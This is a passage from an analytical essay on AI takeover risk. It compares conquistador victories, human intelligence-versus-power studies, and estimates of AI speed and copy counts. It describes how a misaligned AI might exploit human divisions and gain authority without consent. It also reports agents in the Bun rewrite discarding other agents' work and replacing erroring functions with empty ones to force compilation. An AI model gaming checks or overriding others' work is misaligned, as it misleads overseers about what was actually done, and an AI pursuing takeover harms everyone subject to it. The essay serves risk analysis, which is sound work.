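Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay thought he had missed the main cause, which was disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases common in Europe. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* cites estimates that the native population of North America fell by up to 90% in the years after contact. In the Andes, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro's invasion, and their deaths led to the civil war. The critics also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Africans had much the same immunities as Europeans, and malaria killed the invaders.

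The timing in Mexico counts partly against disease as the explanation. Isegoria's *Smallpox, Salmonella, and Cocoliztli* quotes Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, who wrote that a servant of Narváez brought smallpox into the country. This happened in 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage. The disease killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. But it struck Tenochtitlan while Cortés was rebuilding his army, and it killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for about 80 days.

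Kokotajlo first replied that Albuquerque won without any help from disease. This shows that a small force can beat larger ones repeatedly without an epidemic. But Albuquerque took harbours that his ships could supply and defend. Bijapur lost Goa but survived until 1686, and the great land powers of Asia carried on much as before. Albuquerque was the only conqueror in the essay who had no help from disease and the only one who did not bring down an empire, which is what we would expect if disease mattered a great deal.

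Kokotajlo also argued that his conclusion would hold even if disease had been necessary. If disease cut native strength by 90%, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. He thought disease helped mainly by causing disorder, which ordinary wars and rebellions also cause. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down. Kokotajlo thought the losses by the time of the conquests were closer to half. That would be comparable to the Black Death in parts of Europe, and he doubted that small bands of outsiders had taken over European states afterward.

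This second reply is better, but its arithmetic is misleading. It treats strength as proportional to population, and it compares whole empires with the Spaniards alone, leaving out the allies who did most of the fighting. A more defensible conclusion is that a small, well-organised force can take over a much larger society that is already badly divided or in disorder. Kokotajlo should probably have kept a similar condition that he added to his essay but withdrew after reading more history.

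Kokotajlo's further reading also supports him less than he thinks. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he puts Cortés's chance of winning without disease at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. He based this on William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories, which Dyck blames for the popular picture of a few brave and advanced Spaniards overcoming an empire. Kokotajlo later read more recent books and did not change his mind, even though one of them gave disease a larger role than he does.

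### Small forces that lost

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. All three conquerors came from the same small part of the world within a few decades. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, then looked for one and found Albuquerque. This supports him, although he was looking for another success rather than a typical expedition. But he is wrong to say that the conquistadors had few failures.

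In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about a hundred men. Maya warriors killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds. Narváez, after losing to Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men into what is now the southern United States in 1539, hoping to find another Peru. He died there, and only about half his men came back. According to Dyck, Alvarado, Cortés's former deputy, set out to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of the native people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and he arrived to find that another Spaniard had already founded a city in the region.

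In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and learned to fight on horseback. By 1604 they had driven the Spaniards out of almost all their towns south of the Biobío River, and they stayed independent until the 1880s. The Portuguese also lost at Calicut in 1510, in a disastrous attack that left Albuquerque seriously wounded, and Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

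The great successes of small forces in the Americas came against empires with a single ruler to capture and many resentful subjects. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* argues that the Maya were harder to conquer because they were more fragmented. A captive Maya king could not order the other kingdoms to stop fighting, and the last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

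The American adventurer William Walker began much as Pizarro did. He sailed to Nicaragua in 1855 with about sixty men to join one side in a civil war, captured the other side's capital and made himself president by July 1856. The neighbouring countries then united against him, with help from the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, whose company's property Walker had seized. Walker surrendered in May 1857. Unlike the Incas, these countries understood the kind of threat he posed and had weapons similar to his.

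Better-armed colonial armies sometimes lost. At Isandlwana in 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, most of them fighting with spears, overwhelmed some 1,800 British and colonial troops with rifles and artillery. Britain sent reinforcements and won the war within six months. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000, with rifles and artillery of its own, routed fewer than 20,000 Italian and colonial troops. Italy gave up and recognised Ethiopia's independence.

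Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, which is consistent with these defeats. But the defeats do mean that we cannot infer from the three successes how likely the next attempt is to succeed. If, for illustration, one small expedition in ten conquered a large society, a single attempt would probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Spain could withstand many failures because each one did it little harm. AI systems might also make many attempts, but those attempts would not be independent, because news of a failed one would spread quickly and put people on their guard.

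### What would carry over to an AI?

Of the advantages the Spanish had, divisions among their opponents would carry over most easily to a misaligned superintelligence. People today are at least as divided as the peoples of Mexico were, and Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and other humans, rather than one between humans and robots. Seizing a ruler would probably achieve less now. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him when he was a prisoner, whereas most modern states would transfer a captured president's powers to someone else. The world is also more like the Maya lands than the Inca empire, since it has nearly two hundred governments and none of them can surrender for the rest.

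Surprise might help an AI less than it helped Pizarro. The Incas walked into his ambush partly because they had never heard of Cortés. The Japanese, by contrast, learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853. They had to accept unfavourable treaties, but they kept their independence and soon built modern armed forces. People have already read a great deal about AI takeover, so they are better informed than the Incas were, but they might still fail to recognise which system was about to attempt one.

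Kokotajlo was astonished that the conquistadors won while fighting one another, and he infers that rival AIs could do the same. But Cortés defeated Narváez quickly and absorbed his men, and the worst fighting among the Spaniards in Peru came after they had taken Cuzco. Infighting might have ruined the Spaniards if it had broken out earlier, or if native rulers had managed to exploit it. Spanish accounts say that Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez, but Cortés won before this led to anything.

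Unlike the conquistadors, an AI would have no distant homeland to send reinforcements, and at first it would depend on the society it was trying to overthrow. The conquistadors also depended on local food and porters, but the people they fought had not built the Spanish weapons and could not switch them off. However, an AI could add to its forces by copying itself, which Cortés could not do with his soldiers.

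The Spaniards wanted labour, tribute and converts, so they had reasons to keep native people alive. Millions survived the epidemics, and *Pandemics and Economic Resilience in Mexico* traces how some of their settlements, which had their own political institutions, became present-day towns. The conquests are therefore much better evidence about defeat than about extinction. The Aztec and Inca states never returned, and when Spanish rule ended after three centuries, power passed mostly to the descendants of settlers. An AI that could do without human workers would not have the conquerors' reasons for sparing people.

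## Do the most intelligent people gain the most power?

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won partly through cunning, and a superintelligence would presumably be more cunning than Cortés. How much this should worry us depends on how much intelligence helps in gaining power. Among humans the link is weak. Powerful people tend to be cleverer than average, but they are seldom the cleverest.

### Physicists, presidents and Trevithick

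In his May 2026 essay, Patel observes that physicists do not run the world. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract problems than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He instead attributes a president's power to the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

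Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them. He says smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects, such as making semiconductors, that no individual could manage. His example is Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine. Trevithick died poor in 1833, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire.

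Intelligence correlates more strongly with wealth among countries than among people, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that one person's intelligence benefits others. Averaging over millions of people cancels out most of the luck and temperament that make one person richer than another, so national averages can correlate strongly even if nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. Wealth also raises test scores, since rich countries feed and school their children better. Many of the national figures come from small or unrepresentative samples. None of these problems affects the example of Trevithick, who made very little from an invention that made other people rich.

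Patel argues that AI companies are mostly training their systems to be good at valuable tasks like coding, not at politics. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a successful politician's skills and drives. But he expects to see automated firms outcompeting everyone else commercially, "rather than a single AI outthinking everyone else". That may not be much safer, because if people permanently lost control of the firms, they would be defeated even if no AI had outwitted a president.

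A reader replied to Patel by asking whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they couldn't, which suggests that intelligence is an important ingredient of power, even if charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. This seems right, and it is consistent with Patel's observation about physicists. Researchers have tried to measure how much intelligence matters.

### How strongly do intelligence and leadership go together?

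*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.27 after correction for range restriction, the problem that many studies cover only people who have already passed some selection and so differ less in intelligence than the public does. At 0.27, intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership (0.27 squared).

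Even that may slightly overstate the link between intelligence and leadership. The correlation was stronger when researchers relied on other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than when they used written tests, and people may well assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. Leadership in these studies also means things like emerging as the leader of a group or impressing subordinates, which is very different from ruling a country.

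Sweden has better data on people who reached high positions, because for decades its military tested almost every man at about the age of 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men to company records, which showed that about 26,000 of them had become chief executives. The median head of a large company, with assets above roughly $1.3 billion, had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test. He was taller than 74% of them, so in this group at least, Patel's guess about height is wrong. He stood out most on a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, scoring higher than 92% of men.

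Men in the top 4% on the cognitive test made up 17% of the bosses of large companies. They were about four times as likely as the average man to get such a job, but more than four-fifths of the jobs went to people outside that group.

Adams and colleagues doubt that the cleverest men missed out on the top jobs only because they wanted to do other things. They looked at men whose combination of cognitive score, psychologist's rating and height was better than the median large-company boss's. About 18,000 of these men had gone into management, more than 100 times the number who ran large companies. Some probably never wanted the top job, but it is hard to believe that nearly all would have refused it. Experience, connections and luck must have had much to do with who got it.

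*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament about 0.84, equivalent to IQs of roughly 110 and 113. Family background explains only part of this difference, since elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers. The table gives average scores in 2011 for men born between 1951 and 1980. Both scales run from 1 to 9, and the average man scores a little over 5 on each.

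| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The doctors and economists in Dal Bó and colleagues' figures do for Sweden what physicists do for Patel's argument. They are cleverer than the people who govern them. But the politicians are also cleverer than most of the people they govern, and those who got further in politics generally scored higher than those who did not. (Mayors are a partial exception. Swedes often regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, although the mayors scored slightly lower.)

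The leadership score complicates the comparison with AI because it measures a mixture of traits. One is getting on with people, which involves predicting what they will do, and that counts as intelligence in the broad sense used here. Another is staying calm under stress, which isn't intelligence, although a machine might manage it easily. So the cognitive test alone probably understates what intelligence contributes to power, but nobody knows by how much.

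### Can a leader be too clever?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that intelligence helps a leader only up to a point. Suppose a leader is z standard deviations cleverer than the group's average member, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group less clever than the leader. If people can follow somebody up to one standard deviation cleverer than themselves, a share Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) of the group are less clever than the leader but can still understand the leader's proposals. Another 1 − Φ(z) are cleverer and could challenge the leader. The first share minus the second is largest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The ideal leader would therefore have an IQ about 18 points above the group's average.

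*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on middle managers in multinational companies. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, rated each of 379 managers, 171 of whom had intelligence scores. Since the average subordinate probably had an IQ of about 106, the theory predicted that ratings would peak when the manager's IQ was 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, close enough to fit the theory, and were clearly falling by about 128.

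The evidence that ratings fall at high IQs is weak. The managers' IQ scores roughly followed a bell curve, so only about ten of the 171 would have had IQs above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola to the ratings, which has to fall after it peaks, whereas the true relationship might just flatten out.

The ratings also measure what colleagues thought of a manager's behaviour, which may differ from what the manager achieved. According to the University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, he thinks a very high IQ is less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly on results. Paul Sackett, a psychologist who took no part in the study, is quoted in Scientific American warning against concluding that companies should not hire very clever leaders.

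Adams and colleagues looked for a similar penalty in the pay of Swedish chief executives and did not find one. They divided the men with the highest cognitive scores into groups of about 1% of the population each, and pay kept rising with score in a roughly straight line. Their sample was far larger, although pay is no better a measure of power than subordinates' opinions are. It seems likely that being much cleverer than one's followers makes it harder to win them over but does not usually stop one from getting ahead.

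The theory assumes that leaders do not simplify their message, because that might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader could simplify it without putting anyone off, followers' understanding would no longer set a limit. More intelligence would then always help, though by less and less. An AI that talked to each person separately might be able to do this, which is hard for a politician giving one speech to a whole country.

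### Why we can't look up the IQs of dead rulers

Published IQ estimates exist for many historical leaders, but they are unreliable because nobody tested these people and psychologists have had to infer their intelligence from biographies. In 1926 Catharine Cox estimated the childhood IQs of 301 eminent people from their early achievements. Copernicus got about 105, largely because little evidence of his childhood survives. Someone with wealthy parents and a detailed biography would get a much higher estimate.

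The larger problem is that the estimates are circular. The judges usually know that the person became famous, and may take a successful career as evidence of high intelligence. Such estimates will tend to show that powerful people were very intelligent whether or not they were. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's finding that more intelligent American presidents performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins. This pattern fits his theory, but his ratings of the presidents also rest on biographical material.

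The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 Nazi leaders awaiting trial at Nuremberg. Their average IQ was 128. Hermann Göring, once Hitler's designated successor, scored 138, and the propagandist Julius Streicher scored 106. Most of these men had risen because Hitler chose them, and Hitler died before anyone could test him.

### What a weak correlation implies

Suppose that intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, a little above the figure from Judge and colleagues. On average, people would then be 0.3 times as many standard deviations above the mean in intelligence as they are in power. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean in power, so we should expect them to be about 1.5 above it in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 122. Around 70,000 of the million would be more intelligent.

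That is an average, and the most powerful person's IQ would fall between about 94 and 150 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the most intelligent person in the million would typically be around the top 7% for power, which might mean a senior professor or a successful surgeon.

Under these assumptions, somebody with an IQ of 145 would still be about 85 times as likely as somebody with an IQ of 100 to reach a one-in-a-million level of power. But people with IQs above 145 are so rare that they would make up only about one in twenty of the people at that level. The fact that most powerful people are not geniuses is therefore very weak evidence about whether genius helps.

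We can use the Swedish data to roughly check the assumed correlation. Adams and colleagues' figures imply that about 150 of the 1.3 million men, or one in 9,000, ran large companies. If we treat those men as the top of a scale of business power, a correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive ability and power would predict the cognitive scores they had. This agrees quite well with the other studies, although the calculation assumes that the bell curves hold at the extremes, where researchers have little data.

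### Stalin and von Neumann

Few of Stalin's contemporaries would have ranked him first for intelligence, though he ranks first under the definition that Patel criticises. When Stalin became General Secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, his colleagues regarded the post as dull administrative work. Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army and was a much better speaker and writer than Stalin, thought him a mediocrity.

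The post of general secretary gave Stalin great influence over the appointment of local officials, and those officials helped decide who went to party congresses. He also had some luck. Yakov Sverdlov, who had run the party's organisation before him, died in 1919. Lenin suffered several strokes and dictated a note advising the party to remove Stalin from the post. After Lenin died in 1924, the other leaders kept Stalin on, partly because they feared Trotsky more. Stalin sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. By the end of 1929 he had no serious rival.

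Patel could fairly cite Stalin's rise as a case of power that came from holding office, since his talents might have got him nowhere without his post. But other people had held senior party posts without becoming dictators. Stalin read widely, had an excellent memory and seems to have predicted his rivals' next moves better than they predicted each other's. That is intelligence in the sense of predicting and planning, even if he had no talent for physics. His colleagues underrated him partly because they were looking for their own kind of intelligence. An AI that people trusted with routine administration might benefit if they underrated it in a similar way.

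The mathematician John von Neumann had the other kind. He did fundamental work on quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers, and many brilliant colleagues thought he had the quickest mind they had ever met. He also had unusual influence for a scientist. He helped design the plutonium bomb, and in 1954 a committee he chaired urged the United States to speed up its work on long-range missiles, which the Air Force then did.

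Von Neumann had less success with a more drastic proposal, which was to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, and von Neumann's intelligence didn't give him the power to overrule them. His advice on missiles had shown officials how to do something they already wanted to do, whereas a preventive war would have meant abandoning the policy they had chosen.

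Von Neumann never tried to rule anybody, so we can't tell from his life how much power he would have gained if he had. He was also one man with other interests, and he died at 53. His career is better evidence of what a brilliant person can achieve with access to the people who make the decisions.

In The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that intelligence alone "doesn't make us any better at getting what we want from people". As a general claim, this conflicts with the measurements, which show that cleverer people do somewhat better. His example is more persuasive. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers, and he depended on informants, spies and officers who all had reasons to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear. A cleverer planner might have suspected flattery, but he still would not have known how the Ukrainians would respond without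 honest informants in Ukraine or some way to check the reports he received.

### How far can we extend the human data?

The studies are evidence against the idea that an AI would gain power merely by being cleverer than everyone else. They apply best to an AI that is only slightly more intelligent than the smartest humans, has to win people's trust, and has no other advantage. Such an AI would have a better chance of gaining power than most politicians, but we shouldn't expect it to rule the world.

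Correlations between intelligence and power among people are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about people, because the narrow range of human intelligence keeps them low. Suppose a person's power equals 0.3 times their intelligence plus everything else, such as birth, luck and ambition, with power and intelligence both measured in standard deviations. The correlation is then 0.3. If intelligence varied ten times as widely while everything else stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.95, though each extra unit of intelligence would still add the same amount of power.

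No study of people can settle whether each extra unit of intelligence would keep bringing as much power beyond the human range. The benefit might shrink to nothing just past that range, or new routes to power might open up there. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning, and we can't use the scale to predict how much power a superintelligence would have.

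The finding that followers may dislike leaders who are too clever for them is even harder to extend to a superintelligence. Even if people disliked being led by one, that would protect us only if it needed willing followers, and humans did not need chimpanzees' approval to gain power over them. An AI could also work through human leaders whom people already trusted.

Patel's point about groups may favour the AI. One reader of the EA Forum version replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Humans have to combine such abilities from different individuals, who then argue over who is in charge. Another reader pointed out that such an AI is already a collective. If intelligence benefits groups more than individuals, we should compare a superintelligence with Trevithick's Britain rather than with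 Trevithick, who lost out because other people took most of the gains from his work. Copies with the same aims would not have this problem, since each would be as happy for another copy to have the gains as to keep them.

Authority is harder for an AI to get. Every leader in these studies held a position that other people recognised, and an AI starts without one. Stalin held office, and von Neumann had influence over officials. A superintelligence would have to persuade people to give it similar authority or influence, or find a way to act without their consent.

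## How would a superintelligence differ from a very clever person?

The research on leaders compares people who all think at roughly the same speed and can each be in only one place. An AI would not have those limits. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a machine could outdo us. It could think faster, consist of a great many minds working together, or think better. One system might do all three, but the evidence for each is different.

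### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Speed superintelligence*, the EA Forum contributor Pablo describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that it might cope partly by being very small, or by being virtual.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system in many fields. It is best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. It can improve by adding members or organizing them better, and no member has to be cleverer than a person. Companies and scientific communities are weaker forms of collective intelligence.

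A large group of people can make up for some lack of individual ability, but not always enough. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves in an online game. The crowd had advice from several strong young players, and it gave him a much harder game than almost any of its members could have alone.

*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. This is the hardest form of superintelligence to define, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he neglects the question of what intelligence is. Quality may not even differ from speed, because a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so people can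 in principle work out anything that a machine can.

In practice, a person could not work through a large language model's computation by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to work out a single token, and would probably still not know why the model produced it.

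In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that combines all three forms. It consists of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for weeks. The resources used to train the AI could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

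His figures are loose. To show why a government should worry, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He then says both that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that this country can take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Perhaps the lower ratio allows for the time copies would spend waiting for slow software and the physical world. At ten to one, the 50 million would do as much thinking as 500 million people of the same ability, and at 200 to one, as much as ten billion, which is more people than are alive today.

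### How many copies could run?

Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a short time, so whoever trains one already has the hardware to run many copies. Suppose that training takes C operations and that a copy working at human speed needs c operations per second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the computation that went into training could run this many copies for a year:

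copies = C / (c × 31.6 million)

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train an AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ per second, which gives about 320 million copies. By his count, the world has about five billion people of working age.

Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumed that running the AI would take about a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate, and that training it would take about ten times more than the report expected anyone to be able to afford in 2036. Using the report's central figures for both would have given about three million copies. But he points out that the report's full set of central assumptions would give more copies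 than his own, since they have human-level AI arriving later and needing far more training. Its makers would therefore need more hardware by the time they succeeded, and could use it to run more copies.

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed, and that much computation would run only about 160,000 copies. The table shows how the number of copies changes with both inputs.

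| Training computation | 10¹³ per second per copy | 10¹⁴ per second per copy | 10¹⁵ per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

The largest number in the table is 200,000 times the smallest. Nobody knows how much computation a machine would need to do everything a skilled person can do. The low end seems possible, since the language model with 100 billion parameters would need about 10¹³ operations per second to write 50 tokens a second. But that figure is for a current model, which may be less able than a skilled person at most things.

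The formula spreads the computation over a year, but if training took only three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once. The copies could also work around the clock, while a person with a full-time job works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Karnofsky's 320 million copies would therefore work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

Other considerations lower them. The hardware is usually already in use, and an analysis from May 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Copies that a misaligned AI ran for its own purposes would take machines away from paying customers, who might complain. Running copies faster also reduces how many can run at once, because a copy that thinks ten times as fast needs about ten times as many operations per second. The 320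 million copies at human speed would become 32 million at ten times human speed, so it would be a mistake to multiply the largest population by the highest speed.

Amodei expects there to be enough hardware to run millions of copies of an AI model by about 2027. Even one million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would use as much computation as 10 to 100 million copies at human speed. That would take either a training run well beyond 5 × 10²⁶ operations or copies that need very little computation to run.

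The estimate of 160,000 is much less frightening than Karnofsky's, though 160,000 first-rate scientists and engineers who never slept would still be a formidable organisation. The copies would be less varied than 160,000 people, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The formula estimates only how many copies there would be, not whether they would act together.

### How fast could each copy think?

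In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than people on hardware that already existed in 2025. A transistor can switch on and off at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They allow 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike:

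1,000,000,000 / 1,000 / 100 = 10,000

A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. To it, a message's 0.07-second round trip across the Atlantic would seem to take nearly 12 minutes. A mind that fast with parts on two continents would therefore face long delays between them, which may be one reason Bostrom remarked that it might want to be tiny.

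Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 1,000 switches covers only the signal that a spike carries, not the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They say there is no consensus about how much computation that decision takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more switches in series, because brains do most of their work in parallel. Another thousand switches would cut the estimate to 5,000 times human speed, and another 100,000 would cut it to about 100 times.

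The calculation suggests that physics allows minds much faster than ours. It doesn't show that anybody knows how to build one, or that the AI systems we are likely to get would run at anything like that speed. A language model has to pass each token through many layers of computation and fetch its parameters from memory, so it typically writes tens or hundreds of tokens a second rather than millions. A person speaks two or three words a second, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast as someone talking, which is within Amodei's range.

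Writing speed is also an imperfect measure of thinking speed. A model may write thousands of tokens to work out something that a person sees at a glance, or recall in a second something that would take a person a week to find in a library.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might gain a decisive advantage even if it were strongly superior in only one or two respects. Speed, for example, might decide a contest that depends on quick reactions, such as breaking into computers faster than anyone can repair them. It would help much less with things that take a fixed time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic accepts that even a self-improving AI could not find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

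### What large groups of AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs and editing files. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Inc. Russia reports that the company has a little over 3,500 employees, so more than eight agents were running for each employee. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

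*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares hours instead, and finds that by August the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers calculated these ratios by assuming a 40-hour week for each person and adding up the running time of every agent and any helpers it started. The ratios therefore do not mean that agents did six or 19 times as much work as people. In sessions with employees, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for the next instruction. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

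The gains look smaller when we measure results. Financial Express reports that the number of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, but some changes may matter much less than others. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

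METR attributes about 80% of that acceleration to AI use, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. Employees who answered informal polls thought the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

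Why did so many agent hours only double the rate of progress? One likely reason is that people still did part of the work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

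Even if AI did half the job instantly, the whole job would go only twice as fast. If it did 90% instantly, the job would go ten times as fast.

A misaligned AI working for itself would not need to wait for anyone to approve its code, so it might get more out of each agent than Anthropic did. But the people at Anthropic also choose what is worth doing and catch some of the agents' mistakes. We can't tell from the figures how well 30,000 agents would do without those people.

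A smaller project shows more clearly how a job can be divided among many copies of an AI. In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) says that about 64 agents worked at once and that the computation would have cost around $165,000 at ordinary prices. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness.

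Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the agents finished about 33 times sooner. But 64 agents working day and night for 11 days put in nearly 17,000 hours, while three engineers would work about 6,000 hours in a year. By his estimate, then, an agent got less done in an hour than a good engineer would have. The agents finished so quickly as a collective, because there were many of them and they worked around the clock, rather than because individual agents were fast or brilliant.

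Getting the agents to work together took some effort. About two minutes after Sumner started them on all 1,448 files, some began running commands that set aside or discarded others' unsaved changes. Later, when he told them to get the program to compile, they replaced functions containing errors with empty ones. He changed the instructions each time and had at least two other agents check each agent's work.

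The task also suited AI unusually well. The old code showed exactly what the new code should do, and Bun already had tests with more than a million checks to reveal mistakes, whereas no such tests exist for taking over the world.

Bun is one of several examples. Anthropic reports that individual developers used Claude to translate ten software packages in a month, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a program written by "a huge swarm of agents" that imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own computer. The project had 29,684 changes in its first three weeks, nearly one a minute. Willison also quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a common program for transferring data. Stenberg says that his team made over 200 fixes to curl in about three weeks, and that none of the recent rewrites of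 curl in another language contain them. He asks whether these clones will keep up. So far, the most impressive projects of this kind have mostly reproduced software that people had already designed.

### What separates people from chimpanzees?

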